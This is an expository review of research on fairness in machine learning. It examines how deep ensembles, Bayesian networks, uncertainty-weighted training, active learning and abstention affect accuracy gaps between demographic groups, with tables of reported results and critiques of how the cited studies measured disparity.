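*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* reports that, on the FairFace age task, setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the ensemble's statistical parity difference between men and women from 0.194 to 0.057, while accuracy went from 0.816 to 0.818. The same correction lowered single networks' accuracy from 0.794 to 0.789. Choosing the ensemble's thresholds to limit the gap in true positive rate instead reduced that gap from 0.171 to 0.067, with an accuracy of 0.815. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the ensemble's nearly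 unchanged accuracy to its better calibration, which makes the best threshold for each group easier to find.

On the X-rays, thresholds chosen under a strict limit reduced the statistical parity difference between age groups from 0.139 to 0.057 and left balanced accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.788 instead of 0.786. Thresholds chosen under a looser limit reached a balanced accuracy of 0.801 with a difference of 0.122. The stricter limit therefore lowered balanced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points relative to the looser one, which a simple before-and-after comparison would not show.

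Thresholds can also fail on new data. With thresholds chosen on FairFace, the statistical parity difference between men and women in the age task fell only from 0.313 to 0.211 on UTKFace. In the race task, the difference between age groups rose from 0.132 to 0.149.

Rystrøm and colleagues object that separate thresholds require a large set of held-out data and each person's group, which images don't come with. OxEnsemble instead adjusts each network to meet a fairness requirement on its own held-out part of the data, then takes a majority vote. If every network reaches a minimum true positive rate for each group, and the ensemble is competent on each group's positive cases, the vote reaches that minimum too. Equal rates are harder to preserve, since one group may still gain more from the vote. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026)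 also uses ensembles to adjust finished predictions, and extends the approach to regression and survival analysis.

### Individual fairness in Bayesian networks

Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked whether similar people receive similar predictions. They define the worst-case difference as

$$\delta^*=\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\left|\bar p(x)-\bar p(x')\right|$$

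where $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction and $d$ is a distance between two people's features that takes account of how the features relate to gender. A small $\delta^*$ means that no two people within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other get very different probabilities.

Checking every pair is impossible, so the search started from sampled people and changed each person's features, within the allowed distance, in the direction estimated to change the prediction most. That direction came from the network's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the features change. The experiments covered networks of many sizes on Adult and on Folktables, a newer collection of US census data.

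BNNs usually had a much smaller worst-case difference than ordinary networks. This was clearest for networks fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior instead of approximating it with a simpler distribution. Variational inference usually reduced the difference too, but not on Adult with one of the two distance measures.

Even one network drawn from the BNN did better than a deep ensemble. Averaging 50 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws gave half the difference that a single draw did, while adding members to a deep ensemble barely changed it. Doherty and colleagues suggest that Bayesian training and averaging together make the gradients smaller. Averaging helps only when the networks respond differently. If a small rise in working hours raises one network's prediction by 0.06 and lowers another's by 0.04, it raises their average by only 0.01.

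The explanation is plausible, but they present it as likely, not demonstrated. Small gradients also make a gradient-based search less effective, so it may miss more of the bad pairs in a BNN. Like the consistency score in the GAIA study, the measure means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

None of this rules out a wider gap between groups. Suppose a lender's predicted probability of repayment rises by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income and passes the approval threshold of 0.5 at $40,000. Two people whose incomes differ by $1,000 get almost the same prediction. But if the people who would repay earn $45,000 in group A and $35,000 in group B, the lender approves all of them in A and none in B. The gap in true positive rate can be large even when people with similar incomes get similar predictions, because it compares whole groups whose incomes may differ widely.

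The two studies also tested different kinds of averaging. Schweighofer and colleagues measured group gaps in deep ensembles, for which Doherty and colleagues found no benefit from averaging. Neither team measured how group gaps change when a BNN averages its samples.

### Separating averaging from the use of uncertainty

A study that uses a BNN to reduce disparities therefore needs to compare at least three models with the same design and training data: a single network, the plain average of many networks, and the method that uses their uncertainty. Only the difference between the last two can show what the uncertainty added.

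On FairFace, the statistical parity difference is 0.173 for a single network and 0.194 for the average. Suppose a new method brings it to 0.180. The gap is then 0.014 smaller than the average's but 0.007 larger than the single network's, so a developer who cares only about this gap would do better without the BNN. Where averaging alone narrows the gap, as it did for blond men, a method could look successful even if its uncertainty estimates were useless.

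The same problem affects the BNN-only variants in the GAIA study, which were slightly fairer than GAIA itself. Resampling, averaging and the network's design could each explain the difference, and a single network trained on the same resampled data would help separate their effects. The researcher should also choose thresholds in the same way for all the models, because better calibration can make an averaged model respond differently to a change in threshold.

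## Weighting or choosing training examples by uncertainty

Developers can also use uncertainty during training, either to weight examples or to decide which ones to collect. GAIA weights examples by aleatoric uncertainty, but most other methods use epistemic uncertainty or something close to it. Simpler methods, such as plain reweighting or balancing, can also change how much each part of the data counts, so a good test compares the uncertainty-based method with them as well as with an unweighted model.

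### Why uncertain examples can help a small group

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which 98% of cows, but only 5% of camels, stand on green pasture. A network that relies only on the background classifies 98% of the cows and 95% of the camels correctly. Training minimises the average loss, so the few cows in the desert have little influence on what the network learns. The network tends to be wrong or unsure about those cows because the animal and the background indicate different labels. Weighting uncertain photographs more heavily therefore increases the small group's influence, even though nobody has recorded which photographs belong to it.

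Weighting or choosing training examples by uncertainty helps a group only if its examples are more uncertain. In the mammography study, groups with a small share of the data didn't always have higher uncertainty.

### Weighting the loss by epistemic uncertainty

Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, draw several networks from a BNN during training and measure how far their predictions for each training image vary. They multiply the image's loss by

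$$(1+\sigma)^{\kappa}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probabilities and the developer chooses $\kappa$. With $\kappa=5$, an image with a $\sigma$ of 0.2 counts about 2.5 times as much as one on which the networks agree.

They tested this on small photographs in ten classes. They turned 95% of the images grey in five classes and 5% in the other five, so a network could use colour as a shortcut. Images that broke this pattern made up 5% of the data but 20% of the tenth with the highest uncertainty. That tenth therefore contained 40% of all the pattern-breaking images.

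Two methods in the table use group labels, which here record whether an image is grey. Bias amplification measures how unevenly the network assigns each class to grey and coloured test images, with 0 as the ideal. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Bias amplification | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.074 | 88.5% | 13.07 | 7.19 |
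| BNN without weights | 0.060 | 88.1% | not reported | not reported |
| BNN with weights | 0.035 | 89.2% | 12.11 | 6.20 |
| Oversampling, with group labels | 0.066 | 89.1% | 12.58 | 6.91 |
| Domain-independent training, with group labels | 0.004 | 92.9% | 1.07 | 0.59 |

Averaging alone, measured with the unweighted BNN, accounts for 0.014 of the 0.039 reduction in bias amplification, and weighting the training examples accounts for the other 0.025. The weighted BNN also did better than plain oversampling. But it barely changed the gap in true positive rate, whereas a method that used group labels nearly eliminated it. Another method, which favoured images with unusual features and did not use group labels, had a gap of 6.87 points, though it used a different network and had much higher bias amplification (0.167).

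Stone and colleagues also trained a face detector on celebrity photographs and tested it on FairFace. The weighted BNN narrowed the gap in true positive rate for every subgroup. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the baseline was an ordinary network trained for 30 passes through the data, while the BNN was trained for 120. FairFace also contains only faces, so a detector that labeled everything a face would have no gap.

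They note that the link between uncertainty and disadvantage may vanish if the training data oversample the disadvantaged group, and they don't claim that the method works everywhere. *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023), which presents a later BNN method, cites comparisons in which no single approach worked on every dataset.

*RESFL* (2025) instead penalises differences between groups in average epistemic uncertainty while training a shared model across separate data holders. Its measure divides the spread of the group averages by their mean, so a tiny difference can produce a large penalty when uncertainty is low overall. The epistemic ratios on Adult have the same problem.

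### Weighting by past mistakes

Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, use a cheaper signal. They train an ordinary network and record how often it misclassifies each training example over a series of passes through the data. If $u$ is the share of passes with a mistake, the example's weight is

$$w=\eta u+1$$

On CelebA they used five passes and set $\eta=50$, so an image that the network misclassified twice has a weight of 21.

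A large network can eventually fit every training example, after which the weights have little effect. UMIX therefore trains a second network on blends of two examples, a technique called mixup, so that the inputs keep changing. If a blend is 70% the image above and 30% an image with no mistakes, the loss for the first image's label is multiplied by $0.7\times21=14.7$ and the loss for the second's by 0.3.

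Han and colleagues describe $u$ as epistemic uncertainty, but unlike the estimates in earlier sections, this weight measures persistent error and requires the recorded label. If the network makes the same mistake on every pass, $u$ is 1 even though the predictions all agree.

The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The CivilComments task was to recognise toxic online comments, with groups defined by the identities a comment mentions. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group. Each group combines an attribute with a label, so accuracy for blond men is the true positive rate for men.

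| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.2% / 56.0% |
| Mixup without weights | No | 95.8% / 46.4% | 90.8% / 67.2% |
| JTT | No | 88.0% / 81.1% | 90.7% / 67.4% |
| UMIX | No | 90.1% / 85.3% | 90.6% / 70.1% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 92.1% / 87.2% | 89.9% / 70.0% |

UMIX raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 37.5 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 4.8. It came close to GroupDRO, which needs group labels. UMIX used group labels in the validation data to select the final model, but its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was still 84.6% without them.

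The comparison with unweighted mixup shows that the weights matter on CelebA. On CivilComments, mixup alone accounted for 11.2 of the 14.1 points gained. Neither result shows that measuring uncertainty repeatedly is better than using a simpler weight. JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains one model and then gives extra weight to every example that model misclassified. It doesn't use mixup, so UMIX's lead over JTT could come from mixup. The right comparison would be between UMIX and mixup with JTT's weights. On CelebA, UMIX's lead over JTT (4.2 points) is also about the same as the standard deviation of UMIX's results over three runs (4.1 points).

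Han and colleagues also prove an error bound for UMIX that can be tighter than the bound for weighted training without mixup. But the proof covers only a simple class of models and assumes every example in a group has the same weight, so it supports using mixup rather than weighting examples by their individual uncertainty.

### When the labels are wrong

When a network predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, the prediction is counted as an error, so methods that favour misclassified images also favour mislabelled ones. Suppose UMIX gives blond men on CelebA an average weight of 20 and everyone else an average of 2. Blond men's share of the total weight rises from 0.9% to about 8%. Now suppose another 10% of the images have wrong labels and the network predicts their true class on every pass. Each of these images gets a weight of 51, so together they receive 72% of the total weight,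 and blond men's share falls to 2.4%.

Han and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call distinguishing minority examples from mislabelled ones an open challenge. Oh and colleagues found that wrong labels on 10% of the data were enough to impair methods that favour high-loss examples on CelebA and Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

The END method chooses training examples by the entropy of the prediction, which doesn't depend on the example's own recorded label. A Bayesian neural network finds the high-entropy examples, and a second network trains on data in which they appear more often. For a simple linear model with randomly flipped labels, high-entropy examples are provably no more likely than others to be mislabelled, while high-loss examples are more likely to be.

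This result can fail when a neural network memorises wrong labels, which can raise the entropy of those examples during training. END therefore trains the BNN with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels and penalises overconfidence. Oh and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than strong competitors on several noisy datasets. But END also changes the loss and the type of network, so beating JTT doesn't by itself show that entropy caused the improvement. Random label errors are also easier for END to handle than consistent bias. Under a bias like the manager's in the earlier example, entropy can be low, and END would then not favour the affected people.

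Two other methods are also designed to avoid favouring mislabelled examples or to cope with them. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) gives misclassified examples extra weight in proportion to their epistemic uncertainty. A mislabelled example that resembles many others should have low epistemic uncertainty and so receive little extra weight. But the method also balances the classes, so a fair test of the uncertainty weighting would compare it with class balancing alone. *LiLAW* (2025) learns weights from how difficult each example is. On Adult, it generally improved a small network's performance and moved most gaps by sex, race and age closer to zero. Because it doesn't estimate uncertainty as such, these results support adaptive weighting more than the uncertainty hypothesis.

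Reweighting can also make a classifier's predicted probabilities less reliable. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested reweighting that did not use uncertainty. For each of eight identity groups, the classifier became better at ranking harmless comments about the group below toxic comments that mentioned none of the eight. But its overall ranking performance fell, and its calibration error for comments that mention white or Black people was 0.23 higher than for other comments, about three times the gap under ordinary training. A study that weights examples by uncertainty should therefore check calibration by group as well as accuracy.

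### Uncertainty about a person's group

Developers often know the protected attribute for only some people. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, train one classifier on those people to predict everyone else's group, and measure its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Their method, FairDSR, then trains the main classifier, under a fairness constraint, on only the people whose group the first classifier predicts with low uncertainty. Another version trains on everyone but gives more weight to people whose predicted group is more certain.

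They reason that a classifier can hardly discriminate by group where group membership can't be predicted from the features, so a constraint there reduces accuracy for little benefit. Their averages for five datasets only partly fit this. Group membership was about as uncertain on COMPAS as on New Adult (0.39 and 0.42, out of a maximum of 0.69), but the statistical parity difference without a constraint was 0.28 on COMPAS and 0.06 on New Adult.

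The main experiments assumed the protected attribute was known for 20% of the data. Each cell gives accuracy, statistical parity difference and the gap in true positive rate, averaged over seven runs of a logistic regression. The groups are defined by race in COMPAS and by sex in the other two datasets.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.851 / 0.171 / 0.088 | 0.681 / 0.285 / 0.325 | 0.803 / 0.176 / 0.183 |
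| Constraint on true groups | 0.829 / 0.005 / 0.021 | 0.634 / 0.032 / 0.039 | 0.782 / 0.008 / 0.018 |
| Constraint on all predicted groups | 0.829 / 0.009 / 0.024 | 0.634 / 0.049 / 0.099 | 0.800 / 0.008 / 0.011 |
| FairDSR, certain cases only | 0.830 / 0.007 / 0.015 | 0.676 / 0.085 / 0.067 | 0.793 / 0.003 / 0.001 |
| FairDSR, weighted | 0.846 / 0.032 / 0.050 | 0.672 / 0.027 / 0.069 | 0.799 / 0.038 / 0.020 |

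The third row is the closest comparison without uncertainty. On Adult, using only the certain cases made almost no difference. On COMPAS, the weighted version was 3.8 percentage points more accurate and had smaller gaps on both measures. This result is the strongest evidence here that uncertainty can improve the fairness-utility trade-off, since the standard deviations of the two accuracies were below one point. On CelebA, weighting made both gaps larger without improving accuracy, while using only the certain cases reduced the gaps but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

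The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of uncertainty, because training only on the certain cases also changes the size and make-up of the training set. As with GAIA, shuffling the uncertainty values among people would show whether those values matter. The best threshold for keeping a person in training was a predicted-group probability of about 0.91 on Adult but about 0.71 on COMPAS.

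Kenfack and colleagues also trained unconstrained classifiers using only the people whose group was uncertain. In one test on Adult, this cut the statistical parity difference from 0.08 to 0.009, but accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Predicting a low income for everyone would give an accuracy of about 0.76 and no gap, so the classifier may have predicted a high income for few people.

Like *Dancing in the Shadows*, FairDSR uses uncertainty about which group a person belongs to, so it doesn't test whether errors concentrate among uncertain predictions. It also requires inferring a characteristic that some people may have chosen not to disclose.

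### Choosing which examples to label

If epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, the direct remedy is to collect more data where that uncertainty is high. In active learning, the model's estimates determine which unlabelled examples people label next. Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues tested BALD, a rule that picks the examples with the highest mutual information (the epistemic part of predictive entropy), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (2021).

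They generated images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue, with colour as the protected attribute. In one dataset, most examples of each letter had the same colour, so colour was a shortcut. In the other, one colour was rare for both letters. They labelled 50 images at a time, retraining the network after each batch. The table gives the accuracy gap between colours, in percentage points, then overall accuracy, after they had labelled 10% of the images.

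| Labelling rule | Colour is a shortcut | One colour is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7 / 87.2% | 4.7 / 88.5% |
| Balanced by colour | 10.3 / 86.9% | 2.4 / 90.7% |
| BALD | 3.6 / 91.7% | 2.1 / 94.1% |
| REPAIR, with every label available | 0.5 / 94.5% | 1.1 / 92.8% |

Where one colour was rare, balancing the colours narrowed the gap almost as much as BALD did, so using uncertainty mainly improved accuracy there. Where colour was a shortcut, balancing the colours hardly helped, because it kept the link between colour and letter. BALD cut that gap by two-thirds, and REPAIR, which resamples fully labelled data to weaken such shortcuts, left an even smaller gap. A stricter test of BALD would have compared it with balancing each combination of colour and letter.

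These results come from three runs on artificial images designed to have no label errors or ambiguity, which is ideal for BALD. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) had less encouraging results on real criminal records. It used a logistic regression to choose which cases in ProPublica's recidivism data to label. Labelling more cases removed most of the difference in the model's uncertainty between white and Hispanic people, but the model remained considerably more uncertain about Black people even after 2,000 more labels. One likely reason is that a logistic regression's uncertainty mostly reflects how close the predicted probability is to 0.5, which more records may not change.

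### When only approved applicants reveal their outcomes

A lender can't simply request a label for an uncertain applicant, because it sees the outcome only if it approves the loan. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 20,000 applicants, so that they knew every outcome, including those hidden from the lender. They compared five policies, all based on logistic regression:

- The basic policy approves applicants by their predicted probability of repayment.
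- Random exploration also approves some borderline applicants at random.
- Weighted exploration favours borderline applicants who are more likely to repay.
- Uncertainty-aware exploration chooses at random among applicants whose 95% confidence interval includes the approval threshold.
- Counterfactual utility trains the model on the estimated value of loans the lender refused, as well as loans it made.

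Comparing random with uncertainty-aware exploration separates the effect of using uncertainty from the benefit of seeing more outcomes. The two policies performed very similarly in the main experiments, which is the clearest evidence here against uncertainty adding a benefit. Across a wider range of simulated biases, uncertainty-aware exploration had smaller and less variable gaps in approval rate than the basic policy, but so did weighted exploration, which was usually the most profitable.

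Counterfactual utility reduced the gaps most when the recorded outcomes were biased against one group. The main text says it did so without reducing profit, but the appendix ranks it as consistently the least profitable policy. It also had the worst disparities when the income data were biased.

Its training formula may explain some of this. Lee and colleagues define the value of refusing an applicant as a gain if the person would have defaulted and a loss if the person would have repaid. If the gain and loss are equal in size and the chance of repayment is 30%, refusing is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The printed training formula instead gives $0.3-0.7=-0.4$, the same as approving the loan, so it rewards the model for raising the predicted repayment probabilities of people it refuses. That could offset labels that understate one group's repayment, but it could also lead the lender to approve bad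 loans. If the simulations used the formula as printed, the smaller gaps may come from these higher predictions rather than from a better account of uncertainty.

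## Withholding or changing the most uncertain decisions

A developer can also leave training unchanged and withhold any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This is called abstention, and the share of people who still get a prediction is called coverage. If unfair errors lie mostly among uncertain cases, abstention should narrow the gaps between groups, as it seemed to when Tahir and colleagues removed GAIA's most uncertain cases. In broader tests, abstention usually lowers the error rate but often leaves the gaps about the same or widens them.

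### How abstention can harm a group

Suppose a classifier makes predictions for 900 people in group A and 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions, right / wrong | 570 / 30 | 16 / 24 |
| Uncertain predictions, right / wrong | 210 / 90 | 30 / 30 |
| Accuracy for everyone | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy after withholding uncertain predictions | 95.0% | 40.0% |

Withholding the uncertain predictions raises overall accuracy from 82.6% to 91.6%. A developer who checked only that figure would miss that accuracy for group B falls, because the classifier is correct on about half of that group's uncertain cases and only 40% of its confident ones. Withholding predictions raises a group's accuracy only if those predictions are less accurate than the group's average.

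In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They used five image and text datasets in which a network can rely on a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. Each group combined a label with a value of the shortcut attribute, such as patients with fluid but no tube.

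On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group started below 50% and fell further as the network abstained on more cases. On three other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered half of the cases. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 percentage points to 20. Using Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty gave similar results to using an ordinary network's confidence.

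To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the odds that a prediction with confidence $c$ is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid c)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid c)}=e^{2\mu c/\sigma^2}$$

Confident predictions are more reliable when the classifier is right about most of the group ($\mu$ is positive) and less reliable when it is wrong about most of the group ($\mu$ is negative). Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy behaves this way for a wider family of symmetric distributions.

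Abstention can also raise a group's accuracy while widening the gap between it and a more accurate group. Predictions right at the decision boundary are wrong about half the time for any group with smoothly distributed margins. If the classifier misclassifies about 20% of group B and 5% of group A, group B needs at least four times group A's density of cases at the boundary for the first abstentions to remove as large a proportion of its errors as of group A's. This condition is a demanding version of the hypothesis that disparities concentrate among uncertain cases, and Jones and colleagues found that simulated data rarely met it.

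Their remedy is to narrow the accuracy gap before abstaining. They trained networks with GroupDRO, which needs group labels, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset. But in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, GroupDRO made the classifier's confidence such a poor guide to its accuracy that abstaining raised the error rate. With ordinary training, abstention nearly closed the error gaps for comments that mention Muslims, women or men by the time coverage fell to 80%. The gap for comments that mention white people stayed at 0.11 or more because the classifier made those errors with high confidence.

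### Arbitrary predictions and self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues use abstention against a different problem. A classifier's prediction for a person can depend on which records happened to be in the training sample, so that a slightly different sample would have reversed it. They train 101 models on resampled data and measure self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If $B_0$ of the $B$ models predict 0 and $B_1$ predict 1, it is

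$$\text{SC}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is 1 when the models are unanimous and about 0.5 when they split evenly. The ensemble takes a majority vote but abstains if self-consistency is below 0.75, so it makes a prediction only when at least 87 of the 101 models agree. A second version replaces each of the 101 models with an ensemble. These ensembles agree with each other more often than the single models do, so the second version abstains less.

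With random forests (ensembles of decision trees), almost half of COMPAS defendants fell below the threshold. On Adult, the average single model had an error rate of 17%. The abstaining ensemble had an error rate of only 8% on the people it classified, while the error rate for those it abstained on was close to 40%. Those figures imply that it abstained on roughly a quarter of people. Men were more likely than women to be in this group.

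The table shows the error rates for each pair of groups, with the gap in brackets. HMDA is a record of US mortgage applications, and the version used here covers 244,107 applications from New York in 2017.

| Data and rate | Average single model | Abstaining ensemble | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives, women / men | 5.3% / 11.6% (6.3) | 3.5% / 7.6% (4.1) | 4.9% / 10.7% (5.8) |
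| HMDA, false negatives, Hispanic / other | 10.1% / 9.4% (0.7) | 3.3% / 2.2% (1.1) | 8.0% / 5.8% (2.2) |
| COMPAS, false positives, non-white / white | 14.7% / 12.6% (2.1) | 11.4% / 8.4% (3.0) | 12.9% / 11.1% (1.8) |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that nearly all the tasks they studied are close to fair without any fairness method, once one accounts for arbitrary predictions. Adult is one of two exceptions. They blame the larger gaps in earlier studies on training too few models.

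Abstention adds little support for this conclusion. The average single model already had small gaps on HMDA and COMPAS, and the first abstaining ensemble slightly widened both, although the change on COMPAS is within the noise. The conclusion depends mainly on the gaps in the first column, which may be too low.

The Adult figures are hard to reconcile with the usual definition of a false negative rate, which Cooper and colleagues also give. If a model missed only 5% to 12% of high earners and had an error rate of 17%, it would have to wrongly predict a high income for about 19% of low earners, an unusual balance of errors for a classifier on these data. The figures make more sense as shares of everyone in the group. High earners are about 11% of the women and 31% of the men, so on that reading the model would miss about 48% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. The gap would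 then be about 11 points rather than 6.3, and would disadvantage women rather than men.

Applying the same correction to COMPAS increases the gap from 2.1 points to about 9, assuming that about half of non-white defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. The correction is inferred from the printed numbers, and checking the team's code would show whether it is right. If it is, the benchmarks are less fair than reported, and the results conflict less with other COMPAS studies.

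### The FairlyUncertain benchmark

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, compare several ways of estimating uncertainty and then test abstention with each. They use boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The benchmark therefore doesn't test Bayesian neural networks, but it does include four scores that a developer might use to decide when to abstain:

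- The ensemble score is the standard deviation of several models' predictions.
- The selective ensemble, a method by Black, Leino and Fredrikson, uses the p-value for the hypothesis that the models' votes are coin flips.
- Self-inconsistency is one minus Cooper and colleagues' measure.
- The binomial score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is a single model's predicted probability.

The binomial score ranks people by how close $p$ is to 0.5, much as the aleatoric estimates in earlier sections do. The other three scores depend on disagreement between models.

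The first test is consistency. An uncertainty estimate should describe the data, so it shouldn't change much when a developer changes a setting that barely affects accuracy. Rosenblatt and Witter varied the depth of the trees and calculated the standard deviation of each person's scores across depths. Depending on the dataset, the largest standard deviation for any person was 0.40 to 0.45 for the selective ensemble and 0.21 to 0.26 for self-inconsistency, but only 0.06 to 0.09 for the ensemble score and 0.07 to 0.13 for the binomial score.

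The p-value runs from 0 to 1 and self-inconsistency from 0 to about 0.5, so for at least one person in each dataset, the score swung across almost its whole range. These are the worst cases and may not be typical, but counting votes makes such swings likely. For example, if 20 models give an applicant probabilities spread evenly from 0.48 to 0.52, half vote each way and self-inconsistency is 0.53. If deeper trees then raise every probability by 0.03, the vote becomes unanimous and self-inconsistency falls to zero, although the probabilities are as spread out as before.

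The second test, calibration, measures whether outcomes vary more among people with higher scores. They did for the ensemble and binomial scores, but showed no clear relationship with the other two. The binomial score also had the best likelihood on every dataset. On COMPAS its average loss was 0.6, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 for the three ensemble methods and 0.69 for assigning everyone a probability of 0.5.

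This second comparison puts the ensembles at a disadvantage because it converts each score into a standard deviation for the person's outcome. Self-consistency measures whether retraining would change a decision, so it can be high even when the outcome is uncertain, as when all the models agree that a person has a 60% chance of reoffending. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that some of the scores can't be read as standard deviations. The consistency result is the stronger criticism of vote-based scores, since whether a person receives a prediction shouldn't depend on the chosen tree depth.

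### What abstention did to the gaps

The benchmark lets each method abstain on up to a quarter of cases. It uses the abstention rate with the best combined score for error, statistical parity and equalised odds. In its figures, equalised odds appears to be the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rate. The table shows results for ACS Income, a task based on US census data, with race as the protected attribute.

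| Method | Error rate | Statistical parity difference | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.220 | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Random abstention | 0.221 | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.085 | 88% |
| Abstention by self-inconsistency | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0.081 | 89% |
| Abstention by binomial score | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.149 | 0.080 | 83% |
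| Thresholds set for statistical parity | 0.233 | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 100% |
| Thresholds set for equalised odds | 0.226 | 0.101 | 0.079 | 0.024 | 100% |

The best abstaining method cut the error rate from 0.22 to 0.18 while deciding 83% of cases, but the statistical parity difference rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Setting separate thresholds for the groups reduced that difference to 0.029 and still gave everyone a decision, with an error rate of 0.23. But they also widened the gap in false positive rate from 0.083 to 0.134, so a developer worried about false positives would choose the method in the last row.

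The statistical parity result is expected. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can have a statistical parity difference, so removing errors need not reduce it. Error-rate gaps are a better test of whether disparities concentrate among uncertain cases, and abstaining by uncertainty did no better on them than abstaining at random. The equalised odds figure was 0.153 for the binomial score and 0.154 for random abstention.

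Random abstention also seems to narrow the gap in true positive rate, from 0.165 to 0.150. Withholding predictions at random can't narrow the gap on average, so the change probably comes from choosing the most favourable abstention rate in noisy results. Without the random comparison, researchers could have reported a change like this as a benefit of using uncertainty to choose which predictions to withhold.

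The other datasets also show no reliable benefit. With the binomial score on Adult, the gap in false positive rate between men and women fell from 0.058 to 0.033, but the gap in true positive rate rose from 0.092 to 0.122. On COMPAS, again with groups defined by sex, abstention lowered the error rate from 0.316 to 0.292, but the gap in true positive rate rose from 0.183 to 0.196. Both increases in the true positive rate gap are well within the variation between runs. Studies of race on COMPAS had found large gaps among confident predictions, so there was little reason to expect abstention to remove them.

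Rosenblatt and Witter report a better result for regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a student's grades. They replace each prediction with a normal distribution around it and compare the resulting distributions between groups. On law school grades, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions was 0.965 for ordinary predictions and 0.196 with uncertainty included. But this measure can improve without any change in the predictions, because adding uncertainty spreads out both groups' distributions and makes them overlap more. If everyone in one group has a prediction one point higher than everyone in the other, the largest difference is 1 without uncertainty, 0.38 with a standard deviation of one point and 0.08 with five.

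### Where the two studies differ

Although Rosenblatt and Witter describe their abstention results as directly opposed to one of Cooper and colleagues' main claims, both studies found that abstention lowers the error rate, and neither found that it reliably narrows gaps between groups. They disagree about how large those gaps are before abstention.

Part of that disagreement comes from how the studies measure disparity. Cooper and colleagues average each group's error rate over many models before subtracting, so differences in opposite directions cancel. FairlyUncertain averages the absolute gaps from individual runs, so noise inflates the result, as it may have in the mammography study. On German Credit, the average gap in true positive rate is 0.129 with a standard deviation of 0.070, so much of it could be noise. On COMPAS, the gap is more than three times its standard deviation, so noise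 can't explain it. The studies also define the COMPAS groups differently, one by race and the other by sex.

On Adult, both studies compare men and women. If Cooper and colleagues' false negative figures are shares of the whole group, their corrected gap of about 0.11 is close to the 0.092 in FairlyUncertain, and the conflict mostly disappears. The warning against drawing conclusions from a few trained models is sound either way.

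### Who loses a prediction

Abstention can also treat groups unequally by withholding predictions from one group more often. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies models that link images and text, proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Without that independence, a developer could still equalise coverage at one threshold. On Waterbirds, one common score produced larger coverage gaps than another for all three models tested, but on a second image dataset neither score consistently produced smaller gaps.

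A model can abstain at similar rates across gender groups but at different rates across age groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether students will answer mathematics questions correctly. When the models abstained on a fifth of all cases, the abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. It was 15–18% for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11, probably because older students get harder questions.

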